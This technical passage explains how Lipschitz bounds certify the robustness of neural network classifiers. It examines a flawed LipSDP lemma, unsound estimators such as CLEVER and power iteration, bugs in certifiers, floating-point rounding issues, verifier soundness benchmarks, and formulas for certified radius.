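2λᵢⱼ (Δaᵢ − Δaⱼ) ((Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) − (Δaᵢ − Δaⱼ)), with λᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Extra multipliers give the optimiser more freedom, so the smallest feasible ρ can only fall.

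In the two-neuron network both neurons receive the same change, Δv₁ = Δv₂ = Δx. Set the individual multipliers to 0 and λ₁₂ to 1. The pair term becomes −2(Δa₁ − Δa₂)². The network's output changes by Δa₁ − Δa₂, so the whole condition is

(Δa₁ − Δa₂)² − ρ Δx² − 2(Δa₁ − Δa₂)² ≤ 0,

which holds for every ρ ≥ 0. In matrix form, the multiplier is T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, where e₁ and e₂ are the unit vectors of the two neurons. The product TW₁ is zero, which removes the only link between the input and the hidden layer, and the remaining block W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T equals −T. The method therefore accepts any L̂, however small. Taken literally, this certifies that the output never changes, although the score is 1.023 at x = 0 and −0.048 at x = 1.6.

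The argument from the inequality to a bound works only if the added terms cannot be negative. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the first neuron's output by 0.202 and the second's by 0.762. The pair term is then −2 · 0.559², or −0.625.

### The false lemma and its repair

Lemma 1 of the LipSDP paper is the claim that the pair term is never negative. Its proof begins with the fact that if an activation φ has slopes between 0 and 1, then φ(p) − φ(q) lies between 0 and p − q for any two numbers p and q. This lets us compare the values of two neurons at the same input.

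However, LipSDP has to compare changes between two inputs, so the proof introduces a shifted activation, φ(z + δ) − φ(z), which converts a change δ in a neuron's input into the change in its output. This function also has slopes between 0 and 1, so the proof applies the earlier fact to it. But the starting value z can differ between neurons. At x = 0 it is 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, so they have different shifted curves. Limiting the slope of each curve doesn't restrict how a value on one compares with a value on the other.

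Two ReLUs are enough to break the lemma. Let the first one's input rise from −1 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. Both inputs rise by 1, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. With λ₁₂ = 1 the pair term is 2 · (−1) · (0 + 1) = −2. (Pauli and colleagues print −1.5 as the first starting value, which actually gives −3, not the −2 they report. The lemma fails either way.)

They fix this by allowing only diagonal T, which drops the pair terms. Each neuron is then compared only with itself, on a single shifted curve, so the proof works. The best bound for the two-neuron network goes back up to 1. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are unaffected because they never used the pair terms. In later work, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) remark that they keep T diagonal to avoid this counterexample.

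The original experiments didn't expose the error because Fazlyab and colleagues judged the full method, too, against the norm of the product of the weight matrices. That norm is not a true lower bound, as we saw with the function g. In the two-neuron network it is also 0, so the false bound would have matched it exactly.

### Sampled gradients and CLEVER

Other numbers fall below L because they come from gradients at a limited set of inputs. The size of a smooth function's gradient cannot exceed L at any input, so even the largest of a million sampled gradients is at most L. For the two-neuron network, the largest slope at whole-number inputs is 0.929, slightly below the true L of 0.9335. A finer grid would soon close this gap, but no grid can cover the inputs of an image classifier.

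CLEVER tries to estimate what the samples have missed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the input.
2. Compute the size of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 values.
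4. Use the fitted upper end as the local Lipschitz constant, and divide the margin by it.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the family with a finite upper end because the gradient is bounded. The fit passed a statistical test for nearly all inputs, but this is limited support, since a curve can fit 500 observed maxima well and still put the unobserved upper end in the wrong place.

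In high dimensions, the sampling also almost never reaches the region where the same experiments found adversarial examples. The ball has radius 5, and an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 input values. In that many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is next to its surface, and more than half of the uniformly drawn points lie within 0.00003 of it. The strongest attack for Euclidean distance found adversarial examples at average distances below 1.

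In the original CLEVER paper, some scores are larger than the distance to an adversarial example, so they are not valid certificates. With the attack aiming at the least likely class, this happened for 25% of the images on the Inception-v3 image classifier and 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues describe the scores as accurate for most images and the excess as fairly small, which may be good enough for comparing two networks.

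### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and used the staircase to show it. He also complained that CLEVER fails silently. A user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished for some numerical reason.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues reply that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know whether the network contains a staircase and can compute gradients as if the staircase were the identity function, which it closely resembles. Weng and colleagues also measure the class scores before the final softmax, because saturation in the softmax would flatten the gradients. On a 121-layer ImageNet network with a random target class, the average CLEVER score was 0.356. It fell to 0.262 when they reduced the colour depth from eight bits to three, and to 0.278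 with JPEG compression. These masking steps therefore no longer inflated the score, and the paper concludes that its results "remedy the concerns".

I'd want the conclusion to be narrower than that, but the reply does deal with masking that the evaluator knows about.

Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it. The other objection still stands, because no theorem guarantees that the fitted upper end is at least L. The reply itself calls CLEVER a score of an "estimated lower bound".

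The same paper extends CLEVER with a second theorem, which shows that a correct proof doesn't help if its input is an estimate. Let γ be the margin, b the size of the gradient at the input, and a the largest curvature (size of the second derivative) in the ball. The prediction cannot change within a distance of

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a,

as long as that distance stays inside the ball. For the two-neuron network at x = 0, b is 0 and the curvature never exceeds 1.28, so the radius is √(2 · 1.023 / 1.28) = 1.264. That beats the 1.095 obtained from L̂ = 0.934, and it is still below the true 1.533. But for real networks Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling points and running power iteration at each one, so it can come out too low twice over. They then count a larger score as an improvement, which it is only if the score is still a lower bound on the distance.

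### Power iteration stops short

Power iteration estimates the direction that a matrix W stretches most. It starts from a random vector u, repeatedly replaces u with WᵀWu rescaled to length 1, and finally returns ‖Wu‖. Since ‖W‖ is the maximum of ‖Wu‖ over all unit vectors, the returned value cannot exceed ‖W‖.

The matrix with 1 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 1. From the starting direction (0.1, 1), the successive estimates are 0.9010, 0.9016 and 0.9024. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop after one step, with an estimate almost 10% too low. If the starting direction were exactly (0, 1), every estimate would be 0.9. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) give two reasons for not using the method in a certifier: its estimates approach the norm from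 below, and the starting vector can be a bad one.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, measured the shortfall on random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries. Power iteration was on average 3.3% low after 10 steps and 0.14% low after 100. A shortfall of 3.3% in each of ten layers makes their product 28% too low. The product bound is usually so loose that the result would still exceed L, but the certificate would then be correct only by chance, and it can fail for networks trained to make the product tight.

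A valid upper bound can fail in the same way if a program computes it with power iteration. Delattre and colleagues tested an earlier method that bounds a convolutional layer by the smallest of four matrix norms. For one layer of ResNet18, the method returned 2.03, which is below the reference value of 2.05.

### Gram iteration approaches from above

Gram iteration updates the whole matrix instead of a vector, replacing M with MᵀM at each step. This squares the singular values, so the largest one increasingly dominates. After t steps, the result is the 2ᵗ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound after any number of steps. For the diagonal matrix above, the bounds after zero to four steps, rounded up, are 1.346, 1.135, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.002.

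One can also limit the looseness in advance. In terms of the singular values σᵢ, the result is

(Σ σᵢ^(2ᵗ⁺¹))^(1/2ᵗ⁺¹),

which is at most n^(1/2ᵗ⁺¹) times the true norm if there are n singular values. With n = 1,000 and ten steps, the bound is at most 0.34% too high. In the experiment on random matrices it was only 0.0007% too high after ten iterations, which took 1.8 milliseconds against 1.1 for ten steps of power iteration.

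Requiring a sound bound can lower the share of certified images only slightly. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration to certify a digit classifier's predictions on 95.74% of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. An existing certifier based on power iteration reported 95.76%.

The proof still has to cover the layer that the network uses. Delattre and colleagues assume that a convolution's filter wraps around at the image's edges, while most networks pad the edges with zeros. They write that their values for ResNet18 always lie above the zero-padding reference, but their table lists a layer with a value of 4.39 and a reference of 4.41, so 4.39 is not an upper bound for that layer with zero padding.

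A shortcut in the paper by Abdeen and colleagues raises a similar doubt. A number τ is at least ‖W‖² exactly when τI − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. To save time on large layers, they impose this condition only on a random subspace of much lower dimension, and argue that the bound survives "with high probability". Checking fewer directions can lower the smallest acceptable τ but never raise it. If a layer scales one direction by a factor of 1 and maps all perpendicular directions to zero, its norm is 1, but a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions would typically give √τ near 0.1. Running Gram iteration on the finished weights would replace this estimate with a bound.

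### Checks a reader can run

Start by naming the inequality that puts the number above L, and ask whether it holds for the network in question.

| Number | Inequality behind it | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal LipSDP | A neuron's output change lies between 0 and its input change | L, from above |
| LipSDP with pair terms | The same claim for differences between neurons, which is false | Nothing |
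| Gram iteration | Frobenius norm ≥ spectral norm | A layer's norm, from above |
| Power iteration | ‖Wu‖ ≤ ‖W‖ for every unit vector u | A layer's norm, from below |
| Largest sampled gradient | A maximum over some inputs ≤ the maximum over all | L, from below |
| CLEVER's estimate of L | None | Nothing |

The next check is to run the method on a network whose constant is known. The two-neuron network exposes the coupling error because the faulty method returns 0, which is less than the true constant of 0.934. The biases matter in this test because, with both set to 0, the network would be tanh x − tanh x − 0.5, which is constant, and the answer of 0 would be correct. LipSDP ignores biases, so it has to return the same number in both cases, and a number that is right for one can be badly wrong for the other.

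The final check compares the number with a lower bound from the network itself. Dividing the change in output between any two inputs by the distance between them gives such a bound. For the two-neuron network, the inputs 0 and 1 give 0.559, which refutes L̂ = 0.5 but not L̂ = 0.8. The slope at x = 1, which is 0.929, refutes both. Unlike the slope, pairs of inputs still work when a staircase hides the gradient. An input and an adversarial example make a particularly good pair, because the margin has to fall to zero between them.

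## Checking the program and its arithmetic

Even when the theorem behind a bound is correct, the program that computes the bound can contain mistakes. Both the program and the network it certifies also round the results of their arithmetic.

### Three faults in one certifier

GloRo, short for "globally robust", is a training method by Klas Leino and colleagues that comes with its own certifier. The certifier requires the winning class to lead each other class by more than L̂ε, where L̂ is a separate Lipschitz bound for each pair. Tobler and colleagues examined the published code and found three faults, none of which is in the theorem.

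One error is in GloRo's code for power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 at every step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. This makes no difference when the length is near 1. But for a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, each step multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰ and then divides it by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, so a vector that should have length 1 ends up with length 0.09. GloRo's estimate for this layer was 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, almost 6% below the true norm.

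On a full-sized network the error can be far larger. Tobler and colleagues took a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that had not been trained to be robust. They rescaled its weights to trigger the fault without meaningfully changing its Lipschitz constants. GloRo then reported a verified robust accuracy (another name for certified accuracy) of 98.42% at radius 1.58. The test set has 10,000 images, and an attack found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of those GloRo had certified. The plain accuracy was 98.45%, so GloRo had certified nearly every correct prediction, which is suspicious for a network without robustness training. But a user who downloads a model advertised as robust and checks it with GloRo might well believe the figure.

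Another fault is in how the code handles ties. When the certifier looks for the strongest competitor, it should exclude only the winning class, but the code excludes every class whose score equals the winning score. If all the scores are equal, no competitor remains and the code certifies the prediction at every radius, even though a tie is where the class changes. The same mistake in the two-neuron network would certify the input x = 1.533, where the score is zero, at every radius. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that such inputs exist for all three image classifiers they tested.

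The remaining fault is rounding. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, and its square is so small that it rounds to zero. For a toy network with two weights of that size, GloRo returned a Lipschitz bound of 0 and certified everything.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a proof checker that confirms each routine meets the specification the programmer wrote for it. The final routine is specified to return "certified" only if no input within distance ε changes the class, provided that the Lipschitz bounds it received are valid. A second specification covers the routine that computes those bounds. Both proofs are about the certifier, so the effort of verifying it doesn't grow with the size of the network.

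Each ingredient of the calculation errs on the high side:

- Gram iteration bounds the layer norms from above. The program cuts its numbers to 16 decimal places at each step, and adds a bound on what it cut off.
- Square roots come from an ancient method that replaces a guess r for √x by the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x.
- All calculations use exact fractions, which removes rounding from the certifier.

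For the toy network with the tiny weights, whose true constant is 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, the new program returned 7.28 × 10⁻¹². Its square-root routine starts at 1, roughly halves the guess at each step, and stops when the guess changes by less than 10⁻¹¹. The result is about 3 × 10²⁶ times the true constant, but it is still a sound bound. GloRo returned 0, which is unsound because it is below the true constant.

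On realistic networks, the extra care loosens the bounds very little. The certified accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST at radius 0.3, 79.54% on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) at 0.25, and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) at 0.141. These are within 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 percentage points of GloRo's own figures for the same networks. On MNIST, attacks showed that the true share of robust predictions is at most 1.72 points above the certified share. The extra care does add computing time. Bounding the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, though certifying each prediction afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds.

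Tobler and colleagues assume a few mathematical facts as axioms, such as the inequality between the spectral and Frobenius norms. Their proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. More seriously, as they point out, the proof describes a network running in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network uses.

### Why looseness need not cover rounding

A Lipschitz certificate is usually loose, so this gap might not matter if the slack is big enough to cover any rounding in the network. Murray tested this idea on Tobler and colleagues' certifier and their three networks.

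The two-neuron network shows why it is reasonable to hope that a certificate's slack will absorb rounding error. With L̂ = 2 and a radius of 0.5, the certificate allows for the score to fall by 1 from 1.023, which leaves 0.023 to spare. The score actually falls by only 0.156, so the certificate overstates the fall by 0.844. Rounding would have to shift the scores by 0.867 in total to make the certificate false. It won't do so here, because each operation in 32-bit arithmetic has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or 0.00000006.

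A Lipschitz bound proved in exact arithmetic is not guaranteed to hold when the network runs in floating point, because rounding can make the output jump. For example, suppose a program adds 2²⁴ to its input and then subtracts 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic it returns its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit floating point, the numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so the sum has to be rounded. The input 1 gives 0, while the next representable number, about 1.00000012, gives 2. An input change of about 0.00000012 therefore changes the output by 2, a ratio of about 17 million.

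Multiplying L̂ by a safety factor doesn't solve the problem, because the allowance L̂ε shrinks to zero with ε, while a jump from rounding stays the same size however close the two inputs are. This is why Murray's false certificates for ordinary networks appeared at tiny radii. Those radii depend on the number format, and ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers but were below 10⁻¹⁴ with 64-bit numbers.

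At the radii people care about, the slack was enough for ordinary networks. Murray searched within the standard radius of every certified test image for another image that the 32-bit network classifies differently, and found none on any of the three networks.

The outcome changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the weights. The altered networks pass very large numbers through their last layers. These cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The Lipschitz bounds stay the same. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search now refuted 24 certificates on MNIST (0.25% of those issued), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%), all at the standard radii. The true counts may be higher, since a search can miss counterexamples.

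A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic is probably fine for a 32-bit network that the user trained, but risky for one that a stranger supplied. The certifier can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't measure the size of the rounding errors.

### A separate allowance for rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adds a second bound, on how far rounding can move the margin. Call this E₀ at the input x itself and E₁ anywhere in the ball around it. The argument starts from the computed margin at x and goes to the computed margin at some other point x′ in the ball:

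1. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E₀.
2. The exact margin at x′ is lower than that by at most L̂ε.
3. The computed margin at x′ is lower again by at most E₁.

The prediction is therefore safe if

computed margin at x − L̂ε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0.

The method computes the rounding bounds layer by layer. If D is the largest possible deviation after one layer, the deviation after the next is at most αD + β, where α is slightly more than that layer's norm and β is the new rounding error. This error grows with the number of inputs to the layer and the size of the values passing through it. The method also checks that no value can become too large for the number format.

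The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and certified no inputs on the altered networks at the standard radii. The table shows how much the check lowers certification on unaltered networks, giving the percentage of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a particle-physics task, and the two EMNIST tasks use handwritten letters and digits.

| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with measurements |
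|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certificates because rounding error grows with the length of the whole input vector, while the Lipschitz allowance grows only with ε. The input is about 207 times as long as the radius on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times on the 62-class EMNIST task. On CIFAR-10, the rounding allowance is on average slightly larger than the Lipschitz allowance. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses few certificates.

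Most of that allowance is slack, because the actual rounding errors in these networks are tiny but a worst-case bound multiplies the worst cases of successive layers, as the product bound on L does. The last column shows how much measuring can recover. Before deployment, Murray also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic, where the guaranteed rounding error is negligible, and compares the two runs at the input. The 64-bit run shows the actual size of the values in each layer, which tightens the bound over the rest of the ball. On CIFAR-10, these measurements recover about half of the lost certificates.

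The method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers, because it requires the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the relative error of one operation, to be well below 1. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and each operation has a relative error of 2⁻¹¹, so the product is 1.5.

Murray also replaced the exact fractions in Gram iteration with 64-bit arithmetic and a running bound on its error. Computing the norms for CIFAR-10 now takes 20 seconds, and the results agree with the exact calculation to about ten digits. Unlike the verified program from Tobler and colleagues, the new certifier accounts for rounding in the network. However, a proof checker has confirmed only its theory, and nobody has formally verified the program itself, which is some 2,000 lines of Python.

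### When the rounding allowance swallows the certificate

Other verifiers accounted for floating-point rounding earlier, and where they account for it matters a great deal. ERAN is a public verifier whose GPUPoly component bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions of the earlier neurons. To stay sound, GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances build up with the network's depth and width.

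Murray ran GPUPoly's 32-bit analysis on the five image networks. The certified accuracy was 90.46% on MNIST, 0.02% on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and zero on both EMNIST tasks. With rounding left out, the same relaxation would have certified between 41% and 97%. So on four of the five networks the verifier is sound but certifies almost nothing, entirely because of its rounding allowance. Murray then tried a more generous version, which runs the analysis in 64-bit arithmetic and allows too little for 32-bit rounding. It still certified only 3% on CIFAR-10, where Murray's method reaches 27.5% with measurements.

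The comparison isn't quite even. All five networks were trained in a way that makes Lipschitz bounds tight, which favours Murray's method, but GPUPoly had to certify only a smaller region inside the Euclidean ball. When the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool loses any certificates to rounding, and GPUPoly certifies more than the Lipschitz method on CIFAR-10 (41.26% against 35.95%). A user who can deploy in 64-bit arithmetic can therefore avoid most of the rounding problem.

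### The network that actually runs

Many verifiers round their own calculations carefully and are advertised as sound under floating point. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this claim usually means something weaker than users think. In their terms, a verifier can be theoretically sound (its bounds contain the output of the exact network) without being practically sound (its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce).

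The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 1, which is the exact answer. A verifier that adds in the second order gets an interval containing only 1, which is correct for the exact network but excludes the 0 that a computer adding from left to right would produce. On graphics processors, the order depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together, and it may vary from run to run.

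Szász and colleagues prove that if a network's numbers can be added in any order, interval arithmetic along one order can miss outputs that another order produces. Sorting the numbers by size first doesn't fix this. Interval arithmetic is safe if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network, but that requires knowing all three.

To show that this matters, Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. One had an accuracy of 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled them one at a time. They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on five such networks. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in a network that depends on numerical precision and in the hardest of the three networks that depend on the order of addition. All ten detected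 it in the easiest order-dependent network, and four detected it in the middle one. The researchers attribute those four detections to luck, since no theorem guarantees them.

The result for the hardest network deserves less weight than the others, because its hidden behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should cover this behaviour anyway, since nobody can list all the orders of operations that a complex system might use. That seems right for a model from an untrusted source.

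They also argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute, and suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. But a bound can be sound without finding that order. The standard error bound that Murray uses for sums of products holds for any order of addition, though this makes it somewhat loose. The machine-checked version of Murray's proof fixes one order. Murray leaves fused operations and special low-precision processors, which the bound doesn't cover, to future work.

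### Testing verifiers against planted counterexamples

An error in a verifier can go unnoticed if the verifier reports "verified" on a hard problem and no attack finds a counterexample. In 2023, at the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set about vision transformers. No participant could refute any of these results, but they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

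In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built problems whose answers they knew in advance. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen points by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the allowed region. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the planted points that these attacks missed, which left 206 counterexamples. These points are hard to find because the misclassified areas are so small. In two of the networks, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was below 0.001, in regions with a radius of 0.2 and 0.5. The benchmark also includes problems without a planted counterexample, so a developer can't pass by assuming that every property is false.

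Three well-established tools reported "verified" on problems with a known counterexample. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on the same networks, which use average pooling, an operation that averages over a small window sliding across an image. Both tools rely on the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different distance, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. The developers have fixed this bug. The third tool, the 2023 version of Marabou, gave false verdicts on 19 of the 20 planted problems for vision transformers and on all ten for one network with tanh activations. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

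The pooling bug shows a weakness in checking verifiers against each other, which had been the usual method until then. Two tools gave the same false answer because they shared the faulty code.

A clean result on this benchmark is weaker evidence than a failure, because Zhou and colleagues gave each tool 100 seconds per problem and counted a timeout as neither verified nor refuted. A slow tool can therefore avoid false verdicts by timing out, just as the certifier that always answers "unknown" avoids them.

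### Wrong verdicts in competition

VNN-COMP uses its scoring to discourage unsound answers. In 2026 a correct verdict earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong verdict lost 150, so guessing scores better on average than answering "unknown" only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time.

The penalty didn't eliminate wrong answers. The report on that year's contest by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, lists these totals for the main track:

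| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. Agate, which its author describes as an early work in progress, accounts for most of the total and scored zero. But α,β-CROWN, which won, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, are also on the list. In 2025, with seven tools and fewer problems, the organisers counted 55 incorrect results from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA.

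These counts don't measure unsoundness exactly. They include cases where a tool claims that a property fails but gives no valid counterexample, which is a different mistake from a false proof. False proofs can also go uncounted, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. A tool that claims a proof loses points only when another tool produces a counterexample. The 2026 contest did include two sets of problems with known answers, a version of SoundnessBench and a set of logic puzzles turned into ReLU networks. The organisers plan to look into using such answers directly for scoring.

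Rounding complicates even the check of a counterexample. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published results under two rules, one strict and one that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. SobolBox was credited with proving 1,122 properties under the strict rule but only 740 under the other. A tolerance changes the property being checked, so a property can be true as stated but false once the tolerance is applied.

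The 2026 rules distinguish clear violations from marginal ones. A counterexample must lie exactly inside the allowed region, and the organisers recompute the network's output with a fixed version of the software. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample counts as correct and refutes any tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses points. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds.

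Their longer-term goal is to require every "verified" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program could check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, much as users of Tobler and colleagues' approach need to trust only a small certifier. These proofs may be very long, though, because robustness, unlike a failure, isn't known to have short proofs.

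## From a Lipschitz bound to certified radius and certified accuracy

Given a sound L̂, the certified radius for the two-neuron network is the margin divided by L̂. With several classes, the divisor also includes a factor of √2.

### Where the √2 comes from

If L̂ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the vector of class scores, then moving the input by a distance ε moves the score vector by at most L̂ε. The prediction changes only if another class's score reaches that of the predicted class.

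Suppose the leading score falls by a while the rival's score rises by b. Then a² + b² ≤ (L̂ε)². Under this constraint a + b is largest when a = b, and its value there is √2 L̂ε. The leader's advantage therefore shrinks by at most √2 L̂ε, and the prediction can't change within

r = margin / (√2 L̂).

With a margin of 2 and L̂ = 4, for example, the radius is 0.353. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives this formula and applies it to the scores before the final softmax. The softmax can be left out because it never changes which score is highest.

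The factor √2 applies to Euclidean distance, and Brau and colleagues give the factor for other distances. If one measures changes in both inputs and scores by the largest change to any one coordinate, the factor is 2, because the leading score can fall by L̂ε while a rival score rises by L̂ε. If one adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the factor is 1.

The exact constant would give a certified radius of margin / (√2 L). Since L̂ = κL, the computed bound gives that radius divided by κ. If L̂ is ten times too large, every certified radius is a tenth of what it could be.

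A small L̂ is no advantage by itself, because only its ratio to the margin matters. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing all the scores by a constant leaves the certified radius unchanged, since the margin and the Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture but different training. The classifier with a bound of 709.3 has a certified accuracy of 61.3% at radius 36/255 (about 0.141), higher than the 58.4% of the classifier with a bound of 15.8.

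### A constant for each pair of classes

The √2 is exact only if the leading score can fall as fast as the rival score rises and their combined change can reach the limit set by L̂. Otherwise it makes the bound looser. The score f of the two-neuron network is already the difference between two class scores, so it needs no √2. If the same classifier is written with two outputs, f and 0, the margin and the Lipschitz constant don't change, but the formula gives a radius of 0.361 for L̂ = 2 instead of 0.511. With outputs f/2 and −f/2, which also give the same prediction for every input, the vector's Lipschitz constant is smaller by a factor of √2 and the radius is 0.511 again.

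One can avoid this by bounding the score differences directly. Let z_y be the leading score, z_j a rival's, and L̂_yj a Lipschitz bound on z_y − z_j. Then the prediction can't change within

r = min over rivals j of (z_y − z_j) / L̂_yj.

Fazlyab and colleagues use this form in LipLT, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, also gives each rival class its own constant. The true pair constant is at most √2 L, and it can be far less because anything that raises both scores equally cancels in the difference.

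The class that determines the certified radius isn't always the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up is 1 behind the top class with a pair constant of 1, which allows a radius of 1. If a third class is 1.5 behind with a pair constant of 3, it limits the radius to 0.5.

A simpler alternative bounds the two class scores separately and adds the bounds. The table gives the average results that Fazlyab and colleagues obtained with LipLT on three of their networks. Tiny-ImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

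| Network | √2 L̂ | L̂_y + L̂_j | L̂_yj |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 419.83 | 212.68 | 64.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.43 | 18.30 | 11.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.37 | 14.77 | 9.46 |

On MNIST, the pair constants are on average 6.5 times smaller than √2 L̂. On CIFAR-10, they are about half of √2 L̂, which still doubles a typical radius.

With the product bound, pair constants take almost no extra computation. The difference between two scores is itself a network, identical to the original except that its last layer has a single row of weights. Its bound is the product of the earlier layers' norms and the length of that row. Methods that analyse the layers jointly need more computation, since 200 classes form 19,900 pairs. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that the computation can become too heavy for training when there are many classes or the network is very deep.

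### Four radii for one input

At x = 0, the two-neuron network has a margin of 1.023. Tighter bounds on L give larger radii, which are rounded down in the table so that they stay valid.

| Bound | κ | Radius | Share of true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms, L̂ = 2 | 2.14 | 0.511 | 33% |
| LipSDP, L̂ = 1 | 1.07 | 1.023 | 67% |
| Exact constant, 0.934 | 1 | 1.095 | 71% |
| True distance to the class change | | 1.533 | 100% |

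The product bound certifies only a third of the true distance, for two reasons. A tight bound on L may be hard to find, and L itself describes only the worst case around an input. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) also distinguish these reasons in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*.

κ measures the first loss. To measure the second, let d be the true distance to the class change. Over that distance the margin falls to zero, so its average slope along the way is margin / d, which here is 1.023 / 1.533 = 0.668. The certificate is calculated as if the slope were 0.934 the whole way. For a single score,

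d / r = κ × (L / average slope),

and for the product bound this is 2.14 × 1.40, or about 3.

Improving L̂ from 2 to 1 doubles the radius. Lowering it further to the exact constant adds only about 0.07. The remaining gap of 0.438 comes entirely from the second factor, so no better bound on L can reduce it. That factor equals 1 only if the margin falls with slope L all the way to the boundary, as it does for a linear classifier. Brau and colleagues describe neural networks with this property, called signed distance classifiers, whose certificates equal the true distance to the boundary.

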